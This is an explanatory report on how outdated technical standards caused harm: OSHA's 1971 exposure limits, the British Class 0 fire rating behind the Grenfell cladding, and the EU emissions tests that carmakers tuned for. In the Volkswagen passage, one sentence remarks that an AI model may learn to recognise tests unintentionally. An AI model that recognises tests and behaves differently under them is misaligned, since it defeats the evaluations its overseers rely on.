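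The court acknowledged that OSHA might have found the only practical way to carry out "a much needed revision", but said that only Congress could authorise such a shortcut. The AFL-CIO had won on several points, but its representative, Seminario, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate" because it removed the limits nobody had objected to along with the disputed ones. OSHA went back to enforcing only the older limits on March 22, 1993, according to NOAA's training page *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

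For perchloroethylene, the ruling moved the legal limit from 25 parts per million (ppm) back to 100. OSHA's risk assessment had found 6.4 extra deaths per 1,000 workers even at 10 ppm, and the dry cleaners themselves said that shops with newer equipment averaged 23.2 ppm. The court had good reasons to reject OSHA's analysis, but it could not set a better-supported limit, and the 100 ppm limit it restored had even less analysis behind it.

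### Seven years and nine months per standard

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later measured how long the ordinary procedure takes. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months. The times ranged from 15 months, for the 1989 update that the court struck down, to 19 years for a standard on scaffolds.

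The average probably understates the problem, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished. For example, the agency had been working on beryllium since 2000, and the resulting rule dates from January 2017, according to the notes to OSHA's comparison tables, *Permissible Exposure Limits*. Silica dust is another case. OSHA had estimated that a stricter limit, which researchers had recommended in 1974, would prevent 60 deaths a year. A witness before the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 concluded that by 2015 the country would have lost the chance to prevent nearly 2,500 deaths. This figure is rough, because it multiplies one annual estimate by 41 years, but it suggests that a delay in updating a limit can lead to many deaths without any single accident to draw attention to it.

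Officials and experts told GAO that the main causes were the growing number of required procedures, changes in political priorities and strict review by the courts. The ergonomics rule of 2000 shows how priorities can shift. OSHA assigned nearly 50 staff to it instead of the usual five, which delayed other standards, and Congress then cancelled the rule. Officials also said that the 1992 decision had discouraged them from combining many limits in one rule again.

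Deadlines seem to speed up OSHA's standard-setting. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average, which means the other 49 averaged about 100. But Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. The Act sets no schedule for reviewing OSHA's standards, unlike some laws that govern other agencies.

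If workers face "grave danger", OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency temporary standard that takes effect immediately, but it must replace this with a permanent standard within six months. OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five of those standards. It had issued no more by the time of GAO's report. The power would not suit most of the old limits, because many of the diseases involved take decades to develop and a grave danger over six months is hard to prove.

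### A regulator that disowns its own limits

On its website, OSHA describes many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health" and warns that some legal exposures may be hazardous. It advises employers to consider stricter limits from California, ACGIH or the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said that complying with its "antiquated" limits "will not guarantee that workers will be safe", according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits*. But according to *The truth that sickens and kills*, in the trade magazine ISHN, he described the stricter limits as "enforcement neutral", so employers would not receive citations for ignoring them.

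This openness reduces false assurance among people who know about it. Many large companies have adopted stricter limits, and the safety data sheet that comes with a hazardous chemical must list ACGIH's limit as well as the legal one. But a worker who asks only whether the air meets the legal limit may be told, truthfully, that it does, even if the air is still harmful.

In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (October 2014), OSHA asked the public how it could update the limits more efficiently. Claims Journal (2014) reported that 95% of the limits had not changed since 1971, and that all the limits together covered fewer than 500 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commerce. Twelve years later, there is little sign of a general update. AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026), which summarizes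 OSHA's plans as of July 2026, mentions none.

The agency has been deregulating instead. In July 2025 it proposed to allow different types of respirators under many of its standards for particular substances, and to drop some medical checks for people who wear certain types. OSHA (2026) scheduled hearings on these and other proposals from August 19, 2026. Shortly before that, it reopened 14 of them for comment because an advisory committee on construction safety had made recommendations on them, according to AIHA (2026).

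One of the proposals could make the old limits matter more. The Act's general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, which lets OSHA act against some dangers that no specific standard covers. OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking* describes a plan to exclude from this clause known hazards that are inseparable from the core of a professional activity or performance. That exception may have little to do with chemicals, but it would narrow one of the few powers OSHA can use without writing a new standard.

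Some states set their own limits. Oregon lowered its limit for manganese in 2021 (Oregon OSHA, *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit*, 2021), and California enforces an extensive list of its own. Workers' protection therefore depends partly on the state they work in.

### What the law allows for trichloroethylene

OSHA's limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent that causes cancer, comes from a 1967 consensus standard. An employer can comply with it while exposing workers to an average of 100 ppm over an eight-hour shift. Within that average, the concentration may rise to 200 ppm, and to 300 ppm for up to five minutes in any two hours.

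Suppose workers breathe air with 120 ppm for six hours and 40 ppm for the other two. Their average exposure is (120 × 6 + 40 × 2) / 8, or exactly 100 ppm, which complies with OSHA's limit. In California, where the limit is 25 ppm, the same average would be four times the legal limit.

OSHA's update included trichloroethylene and covered only substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit, so ACGIH's limit for the solvent must have been below the federal one by 1988. ACGIH's current limit is harder for the public to look up, because ACGIH holds the copyright and sells its full list, and OSHA's comparison table links to ACGIH's website instead of printing the number. NIOSH classifies trichloroethylene as a potential cause of cancer at work.

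During the 1992 case, OSHA promised to include trichloroethylene in its next round of updates. It never carried out that round, and the federal limit is still 100 ppm. In November 2026, California proposed a far lower limit. The state's standards board expects the change to cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 cases per 1,000 to one, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). The higher figure presumably refers to exposure at California's present limit, in which case the risk at the federal limit would be even higher.

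Other substances also have gaps, which vary in size. The table gives average concentrations in ppm. The California and NIOSH figures are as OSHA listed them in 2021, and the NIOSH figures apply to shifts of up to ten hours.

| Substance | Federal limit | California limit | NIOSH recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene dichloride | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Toluene | 200 | 10 | 100 |
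| Styrene | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An old limit can still be sound. For hydrogen fluoride, NIOSH recommends limiting average exposure to 3 ppm, the same as the federal limit, which dates from a 1969 standard.

Besides OSHA's limit, an employer may have to follow rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates chemicals under a separate law. Occupational Health & Safety's *Coalition Urges Single Federal Standard for Chemical Safety* (2026) reports that industry groups asked the two agencies in July 2026 to align their workplace rules and remove duplicates. Whether that would help workers depends on which agency's requirements were kept.

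### Ways to work around an outdated rule

Other agencies have the same problem when their rules cite an old edition of a standard. Bremer interviewed officials at about a dozen of them and found that they cope in several ways, most of which leave the old requirement in place.

The simplest way to change a rule is a technical amendment, which corrects the rule without public comment. An agency can use one to update where readers can obtain a standard the rule cites, for instance after the publisher has moved, but not to switch to an edition with different requirements.

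An agency can also keep the binding rule general and put the technical standards in a guidance document or a non-binding appendix. It can then update the standards without asking for comments, but it may struggle to penalise a firm that obeys the rule and ignores the guidance. OSHA's comparison tables have this weakness. Bremer advises against the approach because guidance often becomes binding in practice, leaving the public with a new requirement on which it never had a chance to comment.

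Equivalency determinations work where firms need an agency's permission. For example, the Coast Guard must approve certain marine equipment before makers can sell it as Coast Guard-approved. If a design follows a newer edition of a standard than the one the regulations cite, the Coast Guard can accept it once the maker shows that it is at least as effective as the older edition requires. This lets better products reach the market, but the regulations still cite the old edition, and makers can still follow it.

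OSHA mostly inspects workplaces instead of approving products in advance, so it relies on enforcement discretion. If an employer breaks a rule only because it follows a newer edition of a standard, an inspector can record a "de minimis" violation, meaning one with no direct effect on safety. The violation still goes on the employer's record, though the employer may have had no choice because nobody sells equipment that meets the old edition any more. Inspectors can avoid this by taking no action, but then other employers can't know what the agency will tolerate. Bremer recommends that agencies set out their policy in regulations.

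Equivalency and enforcement discretion help firms that want to do better than the old rule. They don't affect firms that are content to meet it, which are the ones that matter for exposure limits. Employers that keep trichloroethylene at 10 ppm and at 90 ppm both comply with the federal limit, and neither needs special permission. OSHA cannot use enforcement discretion to penalise the employer at 90 ppm for exceeding a limit of 25 ppm.

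Direct final rulemaking can change the requirement by letting the agency publish an update that takes effect on a set date unless someone files a serious objection. This works well for uncontroversial changes, but a single such objection can stop the update, and a much stricter exposure limit would almost certainly attract one. Bremer also doubts that OSHA can always use the method, because its statute requires extra procedures, and suggests that Congress create a shorter comment process for updating references.

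### The case for fixed limits

Letting the legal limits follow ACGIH's list automatically would create problems of its own. The law could change every year, and an employer that had just installed ventilation to meet one limit might need a different system to meet the next. Employers and workers would also have to buy a private association's list to find out what the law required.

Automatic updates would also bind employers to values that ACGIH had chosen without considering whether anyone could meet them. According to ACGIH's 1987 introduction, some of these values protect health, while others mainly prevent irritation or nuisance.

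Public comment can also improve a limit. OSHA proposed 50 ppm for perchloroethylene in 1988, then settled on 25 ppm after comments and hearings. The court, quoting an earlier case, said that opening the process to criticism makes an agency less likely to overlook important information.

These are good reasons not to let ACGIH set the limits, but they are a weak defence of the current ones. Employers have had notice of the current limits, and few rules have been more stable. But OSHA adopted them without giving the public a chance to comment and without having to show that they were safe or feasible. Those procedures are meant to produce well-supported rules, but they now mostly keep in place limits that never went through them.

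## Fire classes for cladding and the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread over the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The tower's concrete structure could not burn, but a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 had covered it with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets around a plastic core. Panels of this kind could meet Class 0, the British fire rating that official guidance recommended for the outer surfaces of tall buildings.

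The fullest account of the fire is the final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), a public inquiry led by a retired judge. Its panel found no single cause, and the cladding's fire rating explains only part of what happened.

### What Class 0 measured

Class 0 was based mainly on two small laboratory tests from British Standard 476, a series that began in 1932. Both tests heat one face of a flat sample, and their main purpose was to compare materials for lining the walls and ceilings of rooms.

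The test in Part 7 of the standard measures how far flame spreads over a surface. The laboratory places one end of the sample next to a hot panel, holds a pilot flame to it for one minute and watches the sample for ten minutes. If the flame spreads no more than 165 mm, the product is Class 1, the best of four grades.

Part 6 measures how much heat a product adds to a fire. The laboratory fixes a sample 225 mm square over the opening of a small chamber, heats its front for 20 minutes and records the temperature of the gases in the chimney. It compares the readings with those from a board that does not burn, and uses the difference to calculate a fire propagation index. To reach Class 0, a product needed Class 1 in Part 7 and an index of no more than 12 in Part 6, with no more than 6 from the first stage of heating. A material or "the surface of a composite product" also qualified if it consisted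 throughout of materials of limited combustibility, a category with its own furnace test.

The definition of Class 0 came from Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings, not from a British Standard. The Building Regulations required only that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire (requirement B4(1)). The guidance described ways to meet this requirement, and its Diagram 40 recommended Class 0 for surfaces more than 18 metres above the ground.

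Following the guidance was optional, but under the Building Act 1984 a defendant could use compliance with it as evidence of having obeyed the regulations, and an opponent could use non-compliance as evidence of a breach. This is similar to the presumption of conformity, but weaker. The Inquiry found that designers, contractors and building inspectors came to treat the guidance as if it were the law, and paid too little attention to whether a wall would resist fire.

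### How a panel with a plastic core could pass

The panels were made of aluminium composite material (ACM). One version on the market around 2000 had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two aluminium sheets, each 0.5 mm thick.

In the Part 7 test, the flame touches only the metal face, which gives it little to spread along. Water-cooled plates cover the edges, where the plastic would otherwise be exposed. If burning material melts and falls, the laboratory records it but does not count it toward the class.

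The Part 6 test also keeps flames away from the panel's edges, because the sample is wider than the opening it covers. The aluminium shields the plastic from direct flame, and the plastic can melt and flow away instead of catching fire. The chimney therefore stays cooler and the panel gets a better score. As long as the metal skin holds, the result does not reveal the combustible material inside.

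In a building fire, flames come out through a window and strike a large area of cladding. The panels have edges and joints, and fire can climb through the air gap that is often behind them. Once the aluminium melts or comes away, the polyethylene burns and its flames heat the panels above. A test sample smaller than a sheet of office paper cannot reproduce these conditions.

Class 0 was originally harder to obtain. When the Building Regulations introduced it in 1965, they allowed a combustible base only behind a non-combustible layer at least an eighth of an inch (3.2 mm) thick, so half a millimetre of aluminium would not have been enough. The regulations of 1972 and 1976 dropped that option and stated that a surface bonded to another material had to pass together with it. In 1985 the government moved the technical details into guidance and left this statement out, so readers could conclude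 that only the skin mattered. The standard became outdated partly because composite panels were a newer kind of product, but the government's own revisions had also weakened it.

Anthony Burd, a former official in the department responsible for the guidance, could not tell the Inquiry why anyone had thought a rating for indoor linings was suitable for outside walls.

### Early warnings

In April 1991 fire climbed the full height of one side of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool. Nobody died. The building's cladding was glass-reinforced plastic rated Class 0. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, investigated the fire and concentrated on the lack of cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire climbing the gap behind the panels. Its report did not discuss how the panels contributed to the fire. The Inquiry concluded that the investigators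 had probably assumed, wrongly, that Class 0 meant non-combustible.

In 1994 the BRE scientist Raymond Connolly tested ten cladding systems on a rig nine metres high. When he tested a Class 0 plastic sheet without cavity barriers, flames reached the top within 15 minutes. Connolly reported that the small-scale tests did not reflect the hazard of a complete wall. The department kept Class 0 in its guidance, though since 1992 the guidance had warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous on tall buildings even if its surface met the recommended class.

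A fire at Garnock Court, a Scottish tower block, killed one resident in June 1999. This time the panels didn't meet the Class 0 standard. A sample scored 20.8 in the Part 6 test, against a limit of 12, and BRE thought it highly unlikely that the panels had ever qualified. Yet the report BRE sent to the department did not mention Class 0. The Inquiry thought somebody had probably removed the references deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

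In December 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that all external cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. It said the country should not wait for a fire that killed many people before taking all reasonable steps. Officials told the minister that the recommendations were not substantial, and left out the part about non-combustible materials. The 2000 guidance offered the full-scale test as an alternative to Class 0, so a manufacturer whose product might fail the full-scale test could keep using the easier tests for Class 0.

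### The full-scale test of 2001

For the full-scale test, BRE built a section of cladding above a window-like opening and lit a large wood fire inside the opening. The cladding failed if, within 15 minutes of the official start, the temperature at a sensor five metres above the opening rose more than 600°C above its initial value and stayed there for 30 seconds.

In 2001 BRE tested a wall with polyethylene-cored ACM panels, a type that had passed the small-scale tests. The wall exceeded the limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig, and staff ended the test within six minutes.

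| Test of the ACM panel | What it exposed to fire | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Standard 476, Parts 6 and 7 | The front of small samples | Class 0 |
| European "single burning item" test | Two panels forming a corner, 1.5 m high | Provisionally Class D |
| Full-scale test | A wall about 10 m high | Over the limit within 3 minutes; flames of 20 m after 5 |

European classes run from A1, the best, to F. In 2002 the government added them to Diagram 40 and accepted either Class 0 or European Class B for tall buildings. BRE's panel met the British requirement but fell two classes below the European one, so its maker could qualify it for tall buildings by choosing the British tests.

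Most Class 0 products did much better. Another research project, which the department partly funded, put 35 of them through the European tests. Thirty-one reached Class B or higher, one reached C, two reached D and one reached only E. The project's report did not identify the four below Class B, and the department seems not to have tried to find out whether builders were using them widely.

BRE's programme ran the small tests on 11 products that manufacturers sold as Class 0, and only four achieved it. Either the manufacturers had misdescribed the other seven or laboratories could not reproduce the original results. Stricter checks might have removed those seven from the market, but not the ACM panel, which was one of the four that passed.

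### Why the guidance stayed

Sarah Colwell, the BRE scientist in charge of the project, was shocked by the fire and saw that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. BRE was much milder in its September 2002 report to the department. It called the product an "aluminium sheet", noted that it had met Class 0 but performed among the worst in other tests, and suggested that the matter might need more consideration. BRE thought it should supply the data and leave the department to decide what to do.

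Burd and his colleague Brian Martin, who worked part-time for both BRE and the department, believed that using ACM on tall buildings already breached requirement B4(1). Burd thought the requirement and the general warning in the guidance were enough to prevent this use. But BRE was testing the panels because they were on the market and the construction industry was interested in them, which was hard to reconcile with Burd's view.

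The results were not published until after the Grenfell fire. The Inquiry found no evidence that the department had knowingly ignored a serious danger, and thought it more likely that officials had set the results aside and forgotten them.

The department also had chances to drop Class 0 for other reasons. When it adopted the European classes in 2002, it expected to keep the British ones for about three more years, but it set no end date, and Class 0 was still in the guidance in 2017. It treated the 2002 revision as a way to align the two systems and did not reconsider the level of safety. A stricter European equivalent, Class A2, would have excluded many existing products.

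Meanwhile the warnings became weaker. In 2003 BRE issued a new edition of its cladding guide that omitted an earlier statement that the small tests gave information only about surfaces. The Inquiry thought commercial considerations had probably contributed to the omission. From 2006, Approved Document B no longer included a reminder that combustible materials could be a risk even when the surface met the recommended class.

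### Whether the guidance allowed the panels

Some people argue that the guidance, properly read, never permitted these panels. Part of this argument is strong. Requirement B4(1), unlike the guidance, was legally binding, and a wall that carries fire up a building does not adequately resist its spread. The Inquiry's first report concluded in 2019 that the walls of Grenfell Tower had breached the requirement. In 2017 the guidance also still contained a warning that combustible materials in cladding might be dangerous on tall buildings.

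The argument also depends on whether the panels' plastic core counted as "filler material". From 2006 the guidance recommended that insulation, filler material and similar products in the external walls of tall buildings be of limited combustibility, so the panels failed if the core was filler. The Inquiry decided that it was not. It also considered the definition of Class 0 clumsy and ambiguous, and decided that it covered a composite product whose surface alone was of limited combustibility. On that interpretation, the panels could be rated Class 0 because of their aluminium skin, without either of the small tests.

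The panels could therefore satisfy Diagram 40 and still breach the regulations. Martin accepted that the diagram allowed them, but could not explain why guidance on obeying the regulations would allow a product that breached them. A careful designer should have noticed the conflict, but anyone who relied on the rating alone wrongly concluded that the panels complied.

### The rating and the other causes

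The Grenfell Tower Inquiry had identified the polyethylene-cored panels as the main reason the flames spread so quickly. Its final report explained how the panels came to be on the building, and much of that explanation has little to do with how old a test was.

Arconic, which made the panels, had known since 2005 that they reacted to fire very dangerously when folded into trays, the form used at Grenfell. The Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, certified in 2008 that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. Arconic withheld unfavourable results from the BBA, but the Inquiry also blamed the BBA for incompetence and for being too willing to accommodate its customers.

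A better test would not have prevented every deception. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, relied on a full-scale test, but it had put fire-resistant boards in the test wall and left them out of its description of the system. The Inquiry found BRE complicit in this.

The Inquiry found that the architect, the contractors and the fire consultant on the refurbishment all fell short of reasonable professional standards. Everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. The local council's building inspectors did not catch the mistake.

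The Inquiry mostly declined to divide up the blame, and the contribution of Class 0 can't be quantified. But BRE's tests show that a panel with a polyethylene core could earn the rating without any deception. If the government had removed Class 0 from Diagram 40 in 2002, the panels would have lost their easiest way to qualify for use on tall buildings, and fewer buildings would probably have had them. It is less certain that Grenfell Tower would have been built without them, because its designers treated the rules so carelessly. If Arconic had published what it knew, a competent buyer could have rejected the panels despite their rating. The outdated test made the disaster much more likely, but dishonesty and negligence were also necessary.

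### The withdrawal of the national classes

After the fire, the government banned metal composite panels with unmodified polyethylene cores from the external walls of buildings of any height. It now requires materials of at least European Class A2 for external walls on buildings over 18 metres. The Inquiry says the transition from the British classes ended in December 2018, about 16 years after it began. However, Approved Document B continued to accept the British classes for other purposes.

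The government consulted on removing them altogether between December 2022 and March 2023, according to its web page *Fire safety Approved Document B*. It announced the withdrawal two days before the Inquiry's final report appeared, as Roofing Today's *Removal of National Classes from Fire Safety Building Regulations* reports. The change has two stages:

- From 2 March 2025, new building work can no longer rely on British Standard 476 for reaction to fire, which includes the tests behind Class 0, or for roofs.
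- From 2 September 2029, the same will apply to fire resistance, meaning how long a door, floor or wall withstands a fire.

The 2029 change will have transitional rules for projects already under way, according to a government circular, *Approved Document B fire safety new updates to support enhanced fire safety*. Rushanara Ali, then building safety minister, called the British classes "outdated", according to Construction Management's *National Classes fire testing standards permanently abolished*. Ali said withdrawing them carried out a recommendation of the Hackitt Report, an independent review of building safety after the fire.

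Since April 2023, a new Building Safety Regulator has also had a legal duty to keep building standards in England under review and advise on updates. This makes one body responsible for noticing when a test is outdated, although the department had BRE's evidence in 2002 and did not act on it.

Old panels stay on buildings after the guidance changes, until someone removes them. Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs* describes a bill that would speed up the removal of flammable cladding and create criminal penalties for people who obstruct repairs. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026) followed up on the Inquiry's recommendations in May, and the government last updated its public tracker of those recommendations on 13 October 2026.

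The police have sent prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 organisations, including the ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that prosecutors are still considering charges and that lawyers expect difficulty because so many people and companies shared responsibility.

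## European car emissions tests and the gap with real driving

Before a new car model can go on sale in the European Union, a laboratory test must establish its official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Buyers use these figures to compare cars, many governments base car taxes on them, and under rules adopted in 2009 the EU can penalise makers whose new cars emit too much on average. Until 2017 the figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). By then new cars emitted on average 39% more CO2 on the road than in the test. Researchers have estimated this gap for every year's new cars since 2001, but nobody made similar estimates for Class 0 cladding. The documented damage consists of extra fuel costs and emissions rather than deaths in a single disaster.

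### A short and gentle test

In the NEDC test, a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. The sequence grew out of a directive that the Council of the European Communities (1970) adopted in March 1970. According to DieselNet, the oldest part of the sequence imitated driving in cities such as Paris or Rome, with low speeds and little load on the engine. The test ran this part four times. In 1991 European law added a faster section with a top speed of 120 km/h. Until 2000 the car idled for 40 seconds before the laboratory began collecting exhaust gas, so emissions from the first moments after a cold start did not count.

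The test covered 11 km in 20 minutes, an average of 33 km/h, with the air conditioning off. Before it began, the car stood for at least six hours at 20–30°C, much warmer than a winter morning in most of Europe.

Makers could also use tolerances in the rules. The European Environment Agency's *Flexibilities in the NEDC test* divides these into two groups, one for the test itself and one for the "coast-down" test that came before it. In a coast-down test, engineers let the car roll freely on a track and measure how quickly air resistance and friction slow it. The laboratory then sets its rollers to imitate that resistance. If the maker's figure for resistance is too low, the engine does less work in the laboratory than on the road.

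### The gap from 2001 to 2017

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, began investigating the gap in 2012. It started with data on 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record the fuel they buy, and found that the gap had grown from 7% for cars built in 2001 to 21% for those built in 2010.

The sixth update of *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) drew on data for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including drivers' records, company fuel cards, a household survey, and road tests by magazines and motoring clubs. Real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures by an average of 8% in 2001. The gap grew to about 40% in 2016, then levelled off at 39% in 2017.

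Official emissions fell 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre (g/km). Adding each year's gap between test results and real driving gives emissions of roughly 184 and 165 g/km, a fall of 10%. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost an average buyer around €400 a year in unexpected fuel, and cite an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016.

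The Spritmonitor results closely matched those of the German Mobility Panel, a survey designed to represent the population, even though drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical. A constant bias also could not explain a growing gap. A Swiss motoring club has driven popular models for about 3,000 km each since 1996 and says that its driver and driving style have not changed. The gap it measured still grew by about 35 percentage points in two decades, although it tested only about 20 cars a year.

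### Tuning for the test

According to the studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed, most of the growth in the gap came from makers tuning cars to the test and using loopholes in the procedure. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to unrealistic coast-down figures, which were lower when makers supplied them than when independent organisations measured them. Another attributed more than half to laboratory tolerances. Adding these estimates would give a false impression of precision because they come from different studies, but both leave a smaller share of the gap to be explained by changes in the cars.

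The timing also suggests that makers tuned cars for the test. The gap jumped when they introduced a new generation of a model or gave it a major facelift, which is when engineers have most freedom to optimise it. After the EU introduced binding CO2 limits in 2009, official emissions fell by about 3% a year instead of 1%, and makers met their 2015 target two years early.

Changes in the cars explain some of the rest. Air conditioning and elaborate entertainment systems became almost universal, and they use energy on the road but not in the test. Systems that switch off the engine when the car stops saved a larger share of fuel in the laboratory than in traffic. A small part of the growth occurred because official figures fell, which makes the same absolute excess a larger percentage. This effect alone would have raised an excess of 8% in 2001 to only about 11% by 2017.

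The reasons the gap stopped growing are less clear. Carmakers had met their 2015 target and may have delayed new models until a new test arrived. They may also have run out of tolerances to use, or become more careful as public scrutiny increased. Diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps, were also losing market share after the Volkswagen scandal.

The Volkswagen scandal involved fraud rather than an outdated test. In September 2015 US regulators accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. These cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, on the road than in the laboratory. A newer laboratory test would not have prevented the cheating if the software could recognise that test too. Volkswagen's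 engineers cheated deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### A new test, road tests and fuel meters

The EU's new laboratory test is the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). A United Nations group adopted its first text in 2013 after four years of work, according to the reference page *International*. The EU applied the test to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Latest updates (October 2017)* (2017), the test covers 23.25 km in 30 minutes, which is an average of 46.5 km/h. It includes more varied driving than the old test and no longer prescribes when to change gear.

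The ICCT expected the WLTP to cut the gap roughly in half, but its researcher Peter Mock warned that the new test contained new loopholes, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Both predictions have been fairly accurate. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that, in Spritmonitor data, the gap peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016 under the old test. It was 11–12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023 under the new test, but was slowly growing again.

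Tests on public roads became compulsory for most new cars by September 2019. They use portable equipment to measure nitrogen oxides in less predictable conditions than a laboratory sequence, but they do not set the official CO2 figure. *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024), a special report by the EU's auditors, found insufficient assurance that manufacturers' declared CO2 figures were correct. It also found that nobody had used information from the pollutant tests to look for incorrect CO2 figures.

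Since 2021 almost all new cars with a combustion engine have also needed a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024), makers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, and national authorities collect them at roadworthiness inspections, unless the owner refuses. The Commission uses the car's identification number to match each reading to the car's official figures. By law it must monitor the gap between the two to keep it from growing.

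The meters show a somewhat larger gap than Spritmonitor, whose users mostly drive private cars. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars and found that conventional cars and ordinary hybrids emitted 18% more than their official figures in 2021 and 19% more in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, the gap under the new test was much larger.

### Why the new test misjudged plug-in hybrids

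A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, then averages the results using a "utility factor", the assumed share of driving in battery mode, as the weight. If *U* is the utility factor, *B* the emissions in battery mode and *E* the emissions in engine mode, the official figure is *UB* + (1 − *U*)*E*.

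The result depends heavily on *U*. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 150 g/km in engine mode. If the rules assume that owners drive 80% of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 g/km. If they actually drive 25% on the battery, the car emits 112.5 g/km, nearly four times as much. The official figure would be wrong even if both laboratory measurements were accurate.

That example is close to what happens in practice. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues found from fuel meters that plug-in hybrid owners drive only about a quarter of the distance on electricity (*Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*). Díaz and colleagues also identify the overestimated electric share as the main cause of the gap.

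| Year of registration | Gap for conventional cars and ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed the latest official data, the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km of CO2 on the road, against 24 g/km in the test. Conventional cars averaged 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

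The gap can widen even if owners' habits stay the same, because regulators assume that a car with a longer electric range spends more time in battery mode. If a bigger battery raises the utility factor in the example from 80% to 85%, the official figure drops from 30 to 22.5 g/km. Unless the owner charges more often or drives further on each charge, real emissions stay at 112.5 g/km, which is five times the official figure. Between 2023 and 2024, the average electric range of new plug-in hybrids grew by about 10 km and their official emissions fell from 28 to 24 g/km. Their real emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km. T&E attributes the widening gap largely to heavier and more powerful long-range models whose electric motors are too weak.

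### A correction adopted and then postponed

The Commission adopted a correction in February 2023, after several studies had found that the utility factor, the assumed share of electric driving, was unrealistic. The correction lowered this share in two steps, the first from 2025 and the second from late November 2026 for new models. The German research group Öko-Institut concluded that these steps would narrow the gap significantly but could not close it.

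Carmakers responded to the first step of the correction by extending the electric range. For upgraded models, this offset three-quarters of the resulting rise in official emissions, according to T&E's *Still smoking*. T&E takes this as evidence that the correction encourages better cars. That is plausible because a longer range lets owners drive further without petrol, but the official figure improves whether or not they do. Fuel-meter data from the upgraded cars are needed to measure how much of the improvement occurs on the road.

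On 28 November 2026, a day before the second step was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the delay would apply retroactively from 29 November and that either the member states or the European Parliament can still object. *Good on Paper*, by the blogger LeRaffl (2026), reports that a committee of member states will vote on 8 December. The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids was 78.4 km in 2024 and is rising, so the delay would probably cover a large share of new models.

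### What road data added to ordinary review

The 1970 directive included a procedure for amending the test to reflect technical progress, and European lawmakers did amend the test, for instance by adding the faster section. But a committee can revise a test without knowing how well it predicts results on the road. The ICCT's series expressed this error as a percentage that lawmakers could compare from year to year. Data from the fuel meters also show the error by maker and type of car, which distinguishes the modest average gap for conventional cars from the much larger one for plug-in hybrids.

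The United Nations group began work on the WLTP about three years before the first ICCT report, so the ICCT did not start the replacement of the NEDC. The link between research and rule changes is clearer for plug-in hybrids, where the Commission cites studies of real use as its reason for changing the utility factor.

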